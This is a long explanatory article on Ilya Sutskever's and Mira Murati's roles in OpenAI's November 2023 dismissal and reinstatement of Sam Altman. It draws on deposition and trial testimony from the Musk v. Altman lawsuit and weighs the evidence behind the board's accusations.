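# Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati in the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis: what later testimony showed

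## The dismissal, the return and the lawsuit that opened the record

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had agreed terms for his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave the board. Two of his senior colleagues played a large part in both events. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, sat on the board and joined in the dismissal. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director, but the board made her interim chief executive. Both soon backed Altman's return, and both left OpenAI in 2024.

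The public learned little at the time about what Sutskever or Murati had told the board. Most of what is now known comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that made internal documents and sworn testimony public between 2025 and 2026.

### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability in any subject) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital through a for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Investors, including Microsoft, had no say in who sat on that board. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike.

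The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked at OpenAI, where Brockman was president and also chaired the board. The other three, the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left between January and July that year, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

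Those departures cut the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the number needed to remove a director from five to four. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any other director in writing, with no warning or formal meeting. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to help, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever to reach four. Murati had no vote, but her job gave her influence. She had been at OpenAI since 2018 and, by the board's own account, already led its research, product and safety work.

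### From 16 to 29 November 2023

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the decision on Thursday 16 November. They told Altman on a video call the next day, around noon in San Francisco. Sutskever then invited Brockman to another call and gave him the news.

OpenAI (2023) publicly attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process". The board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work, and it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example of anything Altman had misstated or withheld. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive, called her "exceptionally qualified", and said that Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Sutskever defended the removal at a staff meeting and denied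 that it was a hostile takeover.

By Saturday the press was reporting that the directors were discussing Altman's return and their own resignations. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. By then Murati, two days into the job, was trying to rehire both men. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

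In a letter that circulated on Monday 20 November, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Fortune reported that day that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed; a later count was 745 of 770. Sutskever signed too, although he was still on the board and his signature had made Altman's removal possible. He also said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

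The two sides reached a deal on 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would have a board seat for the time being. Altman also accepted an investigation into the affair. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

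OpenAI announced the new arrangement on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which contained messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Altman thanked her for serving the company "selflessly". He wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. To an outsider, Sutskever looked like a repentant conspirator and Murati like a loyal deputy who had held the company together. Her complaints about Altman, and her messages with him during the crisis, came out later.

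### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board to oversee the investigation, and on 8 December they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings.

WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and judged that the announcement of 17 November had given the board's reasons accurately. It found that worries about safety, security or the speed of OpenAI's work had not led the directors to act, and neither had the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. That contradicted an account that had circulated since the first weekend. According to Fortune, The New York Times had reported that Sutskever thought Altman was rushing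 technology to market without weighing the risks.

The lawyers were harsher about the old board's procedure. They found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to answer. These findings are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original announcement, even though WilmerHale endorsed its account of the board's decision and reasons.

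OpenAI relied on the conclusion that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. It leaves open whether they were wrong to do so and whether the complaints against him were true. The new board nonetheless expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman got his board seat back.

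OpenAI released the summary but no report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary mentions "management and governance issues" that had reached the old board, but not who raised them, what they were, or whether the lawyers believed them. It names neither Sutskever nor Murati. Altman later recalled that the new directors heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed that. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the work, had joined the board under the same deal that brought Altman back. That does not make the findings wrong, but outsiders could not check them without the underlying evidence.

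### What Musk sued over

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then brought the federal case that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business, and Microsoft of helping them.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that the entire case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legally binding agreement about the purpose the money would serve, according to Fortune (2025). Musk also claimed fraud. By January 2026 he was seeking between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). He later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm and that Altman lose his seat on the board.

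OpenAI (2025) responded in a court filing that Musk had wanted the company for himself. It said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had refused in 2017 and 2018 to give him control or to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and that he had quit as a result. Musk now owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI portrayed the suit as an attempt to damage a rival.

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence before trial, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal, although Musk's claims were not about the events of November 2023. Hixson agreed that the documents were "relevant" to the charitable trust and fraud claims, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. Musk alleged that Altman had deceived him, and the board had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. Musk's lawyers also used the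 episode against Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, they described as instrumental in restoring Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return.

### How the evidence came out

Sutskever gave a deposition, sworn questioning by lawyers before trial, in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows lawyers for opposing sides questioning him about the same events. Steven Molo, for Musk, asked about a 52-page memo in which Sutskever had accused Altman of persistent lying. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, asked how carefully Sutskever had checked the memo and how competent the board had been. When Sutskever's own lawyer objected that the board's process had nothing to do with the suit, Eddy cited the magistrate's ruling. Much of the detail about the dismissal is on record because both sides thought it would help them.

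The transcript became public about a month later. Chelsea_Sun (2025) summarised it in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* on 2 November. (The ten hours are doubtful, since Sutskever's lawyer said during the session that he was available for no more than seven.)

The deposition also led to a dispute over another memo, in which Sutskever criticised Brockman. He had sent it to the directors in a self-deleting form, and Musk's lawyers learned only from Sutskever's testimony that a copy survived. Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI. MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order for the memo on 31 October.

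A much larger release followed in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages. These included partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). Outsiders could compare the sworn accounts of several participants for the first time, though only the portions that the parties had filed.

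The jury heard a narrower selection of the evidence. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had independently investigated the dismissal. They could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but little more, because she reasoned that going further would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also excluded as hearsay the best-known press reconstruction of Altman's removal, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2025, along with testimony that quoted it. The jurors therefore heard about November 2023 from people who had been there, without OpenAI's official verdict on it.

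Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Toner and Murati appeared on video, and Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. Toner explained the dismissal more fully than the board had in 2023. She said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Altman testified on 12 May. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

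Sutskever testified that he had accused Altman of lying, which helped Musk's case. But according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he also testified that nobody had ever promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which contradicted a central part of Musk's claim.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

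The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they had been right to remove him. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the three-year time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had said during the trial that it came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", but the jurors did not have to decide whose account of November 2023 they believed.

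Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. Musk objects that nobody decided whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Even if he wins a new trial on that question, Altman's dismissal would come up again only as evidence about Altman's credibility, because Musk did not sue over it.

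## Sutskever's memo and his sworn account of it

Before the lawsuit made the record public, the best account of the dismissal was a Wall Street Journal article of March 2025, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers later kept from the jury. Keach Hagey took the article from her forthcoming book about OpenAI and drew on insiders' accounts. She reported that the directors had come to distrust Altman because he had misstated some things and kept others from them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises several examples. In the winter of 2022, he told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup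 Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

*OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, highlights two more episodes from Hagey's article that involved Sutskever. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct the company's research. He had also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, though McCauley had not said this.

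Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had not spoken to Hagey, so his answers are a check on a few sentences of her reporting. He agreed with her account that he had been waiting for the board to change in a way that would allow Altman's replacement. He had wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 produced one. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removing him had not seemed feasible until then.

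Hagey also wrote that Sutskever expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the news and was astounded by their reaction. Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, or "to feel strongly either way". By either account, he badly misjudged the staff, since within three days most of them had threatened to leave.

### The memo

Sutskever first raised his complaints with the independent directors in conversation. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns. After some of these talks, the directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, but could not remember when it was made.

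On the first page of the resulting 52-page memo about Altman, Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He arranged the examples under headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". In another section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, the panel that reviewed OpenAI's models for risk before release.

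One of Sutskever's complaints, if accurate, shows that Altman was evasive but not that he lied. It concerned Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader who now runs its rival Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to take charge of all research at OpenAI and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused these conditions outright, and faulted him for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

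Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". When Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

Later press reports put Sutskever's memos at about 70 pages in total. That figure includes his separate memo on Brockman, so it need not conflict with the 52 pages in the deposition. The memos drew new attention in April 2026, when the New Yorker described them alongside material by Amodei. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors had taken the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role.

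### How much Sutskever had checked

Sutskever told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" about what he put in the memo. He also said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, then went through individual allegations and asked him how he knew each one.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | He did not speak to Lightcap |
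| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman had lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's view of a safety review | Murati, who supplied the screenshots | He did not speak to Kwon |
| Altman had retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati supplied at least some of the screenshots | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on their meetings |
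| Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | Partly his own dealings with Altman | He knew his own side of it directly |

Sutskever wrote that Altman had created chaos at Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he ran before OpenAI, and that he had started many new projects and pitted people against each other there. If true, this would suggest a habit that went back years. But the story had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before the directors read it, and the testimony does not establish how Lightcap knew.

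Sutskever testified that the Stripe claim came from Murati. "Mira told me," he said. Eddy asked why he had not checked with Brockman, a colleague and fellow director who had worked at Stripe. Sutskever replied, "It didn't occur to me," and said he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

He gave the same answer about the other people named in the memo. Sutskever did not cite the need for secrecy, though it would have been a reasonable excuse, since any of them might have alerted Altman. The other directors were also partly responsible for the failure to investigate, because he had given them leads. He suggested that they talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and listed a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had approached McGrew or Ryder, and knew of nobody who had spoken to Welinder. He did not recall any discussion with the other directors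 about contacting any of them.

The screenshots are stronger evidence than the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe because they preserve what people wrote at the time. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever thought had also come from Murati. But Murati supplied the screenshots, and the reliability of a message recounting a conversation depends on the person who wrote it.

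In the Pachocki episode, by contrast, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things" about how OpenAI would be run. He had heard Altman's assurances to him directly, but he would have needed Pachocki or a document to know what Altman had told Pachocki. Eddy asked whether he had perceived this as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment, and Eddy moved on without an answer. Altman might have been deceiving both men, or telling each what he wanted to hear to put off a quarrel. Sutskever was also hardly neutral, if Hagey was right that the dispute was over who would direct research.

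The alleged lie about McCauley would be stronger evidence still, since Altman supposedly told it directly to Sutskever. When Eddy asked about removing Toner, Sutskever recalled discussing it with Altman and supporting it at one point. He considered Toner's article, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish. But he could not remember the specifics of what he and Altman had said.

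By 2025 he was more cautious about his sources. Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the safety review mentioned in the memo. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. At the time he thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He now considered such knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process that led to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

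Sutskever did not retract his claims. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety review, he said no. He regretted how he had acted. The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023 and of what Murati had told him, but much weaker evidence of what Altman had done.

### His testimony at trial

Sutskever stood by the central accusation in court on 11 May 2026, testifying that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This helps reconcile his known worries about safety with WilmerHale's finding that the board had not acted on safety grounds. His complaint was about how Altman ran the company, and he thought a company run that way could not be trusted to develop AGI safely.

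Press accounts differ on how long Sutskever had prepared. Reuters reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. A CNN report in Wang's live updates said "months". In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for a year and that the directors asked for screenshots only after he had begun talking to them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* likewise reports that he thought about his concerns for about a year. He may have collected material for part of that time, but the claim that he gathered evidence at the board's request for a full year does not fit his earlier testimony.

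Sutskever also testified that he and Murati had discussed Altman's removal "for a long time". Because Murati had also supplied most of his evidence, these discussions were another reason to check her information, though they do not make it false.

### Why he backed Altman's return

At trial, Sutskever explained why he changed sides within three days of the dismissal. He had felt that otherwise the company "would be destroyed", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*.

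Sutskever called his reversal a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Wang applied the phrase only to "the situation", which could suggest that Sutskever meant the dismissal. But Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that he used it when a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself, and Observer also linked it to his call for Altman's reinstatement.

Sutskever testified in his deposition that, after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, by his account, replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. Hagey reported a similarly tense meeting at which executives threatened to quit unless the board explained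 itself or resigned within 30 minutes.

Fear for the company is a plausible motive. Sutskever could believe that Altman had lied and still prefer him to the collapse of OpenAI. This motive also fits his misjudgement of the staff. According to Reuters, he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft was preparing to take in Altman, Brockman and other employees.

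### The Anthropic merger talks

Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November or the day after, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. They expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. The Information noted that a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

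Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive. After the transcript came out, Toner publicly disputed this, writing that she was not the one who made the call happen and that she disagreed with his recollection of the others as supportive, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*.

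Part of her denial addresses a claim Sutskever did not make. Marketing AI Institute reported that he had identified her as suggesting the merger, but in the deposition he said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. They do disagree about the directors' attitude. He was under oath, unlike her, but his memory was hazy. When Eddy asked whether all the others had been supportive, he weakened his account, saying only that none were "unsupportive". At trial he confirmed that the talks took place. Anthropic does not appear to have given its own version.

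Eddy had first asked about Toner's past association with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She established that Holden Karnofsky, also associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei. The questions seemed meant to suggest that Toner favoured a rival. That suggestion does little to explain the dismissal, since Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and opposed the merger himself.

### His interests as a witness

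At the deposition, Sutskever said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not worried about losing his OpenAI shares, but his lawyer told him not to say what they were worth. In May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November. That made him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

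He also believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had received no bills and told Molo, "I don't know who else it would be." He said he had not discussed the lawsuit or the deposition with anyone at the company.

A Musk victory could have cost Sutskever a fortune, so his testimony that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit matched his financial interest. His accusation that Altman had lied went against that interest, which makes the accusation somewhat more credible. But Sutskever also has an interest opposed to OpenAI's, because he now runs a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

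### The directors' reasons and Altman's answer

Piedmont Exedra reported that the board relied "in part" on the memo when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. McCauley, whose recorded testimony the jury watched on 7 May, described "buckets of concerns" about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as quoted in The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors were hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported the same charge. McCauley also doubted that the nonprofit board was still really overseeing the for-profit arm, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

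Some of these reasons did not depend on Sutskever or Murati. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors knew this firsthand, and they also knew what Altman had told them about the GPT-4 approvals. They probably would not have acted on such grounds alone, since Toner traced the decision to Sutskever's approach and they needed his vote.

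At trial Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He criticised how the board had handled his removal and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, according to Wang. His denial was general and did not address the memo's examples one by one.

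## Murati's part, from her 2022 complaints to her 2026 testimony

Most of the screenshots behind Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who had taken her own complaints to Altman a year earlier. On 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she wrote a list of objections to how he managed the company and apparently gave it to him directly. The document became public through the trial, and Field (2026) quotes from it in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

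Murati wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" caused "chaos and churn". She said OpenAI's leaders talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly, because they were under constant pressure to change priorities and move people around. She also said Altman and the other executives disagreed about how important the applied AI team was. She objected that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Musk's lawyers later said in a filing, excerpted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion.

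She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her: "I don't want to find out from others." He often told her that a team was failing and, in the same conversation, that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. In that case, she wrote, he should come to her and set up detailed reviews until he understood the situation. She also asked him to propose changes through official channels.

All of this assumed that Altman would go on running OpenAI. The passages Field quotes contain two of the charges Murati later made under oath, that he created chaos and that he undermined her, but they do not accuse him of lying. In 2022, when colleagues heard that a rival, Stability AI, was about to release a model similar to one of OpenAI's, she also texted that rushing theirs out "at any cost" was "not in line at all with my motivations".

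### The March 2024 report and her reply

The public first heard of Murati's complaints on 7 March 2024, when The New York Times reported that she had played a key role in Altman's removal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), the newspaper's sources said she had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. The memo may be the 2022 document. The sources said she had described him as winning colleagues' support for his decisions, then undermining anyone who challenged him or took too long to decide. The directors feared that she and Sutskever would leave because of him and that other talented staff would follow.

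Murati answered that night on OpenAI's internal Slack, in a note that the Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) made public. She said she had a "strong and productive partnership" with Altman and had never been shy about giving him feedback. When individual directors asked her about him, she wrote, she gave them "all feedback Sam already knew" (quoted in Ben's Bites' *CTO's feedback and ousted CEO*). She denied being responsible for the old board's actions or supporting them, and said she had "fought the actions aggressively". She accused the newspaper's sources of being former directors who wanted a scapegoat.

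Murati was still chief technology officer and worked for Altman. The next day OpenAI published its summary of the WilmerHale review and gave him back his board seat, so she had good reason to play down her differences with him.

The 2022 document supports part of the note, confirming that Altman had heard Murati's complaints about his management long before the directors did. But "all feedback Sam already knew" is hard to apply to everything she passed on in 2023. By Sutskever's account, she also passed on the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe and supplied screenshots of other people's messages, none of which was feedback she had given to Altman.

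Accounts also differ on who approached whom. Isaac wrote that Murati "approached the board", while she said in her note to employees that the directors came to her. Sutskever was a director, so she could have been referring to her dealings with him, but few employees would have guessed from the note that she had supplied most of his evidence.

### Her deposition

According to Heath, Murati gave her deposition in 2025, but the jury did not watch the video until 6 May 2026, so the answers that newspapers reported that week were months old. She gave them after leaving OpenAI, when she no longer had to protect a working relationship with Altman. She had also founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gave her some interest in making OpenAI look badly run.

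Her description of Altman was much harsher than in the Slack note. A lawyer asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had found him candid and honest with her, and she replied, "Not always," according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She answered "yes" when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had set executives against one another. What worried her, she said, was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also quotes her as saying that he was "creating chaos". (Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk, which is evidently a slip.)

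Murati said her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had an extremely hard job in a complex organization and had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do her job. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

That last statement is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony five days later that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because Murati could have discussed a dismissal at length and still opposed it, or supported it in principle and recoiled when it happened. But Sutskever's account suggests that she did much more than give feedback when asked. Press reports of her deposition do not mention her being asked about those talks.

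### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Murati's most specific accusation concerned a safety review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

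Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who then headed the legal department. She testified that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" and called the difference a "misalignment". When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling her the truth, she said no.

Murati's account is better evidence than the version in Sutskever's memo because she spoke to Kwon, which Sutskever never did. She heard Altman's and Kwon's accounts herself and could swear that they differed. But her reported testimony does not show that she knew directly what Kwon or his lawyers had told Altman. Kwon might have given a qualified answer that Altman took as permission, or might have changed his mind before she asked. Altman lied only if he knew that the lawyers had made no such decision, which Murati had to infer.

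McCauley testified that Altman's claim about the legal department was one of the board's reasons for dismissing him, and Heath quotes her as explaining that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever said those screenshots came from Murati. All three accounts therefore depend on Murati, which makes them weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. The screenshots would be stronger evidence if they included messages written by Altman or Kwon.

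OpenAI does not seem to have skipped the review. Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. The accusation is that Altman gave a false reason for avoiding a safety check. Whether he wanted to avoid it is unclear, since Sutskever acknowledged in 2025 that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

Apart from anything Murati told them, the directors had caught Altman in an apparent misstatement to them about GPT-4's safety approvals. This gave them some reason to believe her account of a similar one.

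Musk's lawyers cited Murati's testimony when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman defended his honesty in general terms, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have given a specific public answer about GPT-4 Turbo. When The Verge asked him why he thought the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them".

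### Her messages during the crisis

The exhibits show that within two days of Altman's dismissal, Murati was working for his return. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from early Sunday evening, 19 November 2023, to Monday morning. She was in touch with the directors, who did not want him in the meeting, and told him what they were saying.

During the negotiations, Altman asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." She was describing the state of the negotiations, not her opinion of Altman. The exchange inspired many memes during the trial (Fortune, 2026).

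Altman offered to walk away if that would help. Murati answered that the directors were convinced of their decision and had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". He asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She told him they wanted a new chief executive that night, and that it would not be her. The replacement was Emmett Shear, described in the exchange as "rando twitch guy". She hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

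Altman also asked whether it was time to send the directors the employee letter. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors did not care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi". He asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. So she had used her position as interim chief executive to try to reverse Altman's firing before the directors replaced her.

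In the messages Field quotes, Murati presents the case against Altman as the directors' and does not tell him that she had supplied part of it. She may have been trying to be tactful during an emergency, but it left Altman dealing with an ally who knew far more about the complaints than she told him.

She also sent Nadella messages between 17 and 20 November, many of which he did not answer. In one she told him she was not putting her name on "this". She seems to have meant the directors' statement that Sunday, in which they stood by the dismissal and said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company. On Monday she asked him for a public statement of support to bring the team together, because OpenAI must not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon". Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had founded xAI that year.

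Early on Monday Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. She said she thought so because Sutskever had "signed our petition". By then she was trying to remove the directors as well as restore Altman.

Murati's name came first on the employee letter. Its signatories complained that the directors had harmed the company in how they dismissed Altman, and that they had then replaced Murati as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". These objections concerned the directors' handling of the affair, so Murati could make them without withdrawing anything she had said about Altman.

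### Toner's criticism and Murati's defence

Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She and the other directors had expected Murati's support after the dismissal, but Toner found her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. She said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realizing "that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati had failed to understand, "either willfully or not", that she could have made the decision legitimate herself.

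Toner had a point about Murati's influence. She complained that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling staff that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in Altman's dismissal. The day after the dismissal, according to Fortune (2023), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap assured employees in a memo that it had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Staff might have taken the board's decision more seriously if Murati, who was then running the company, had told them that she too had found Altman dishonest.

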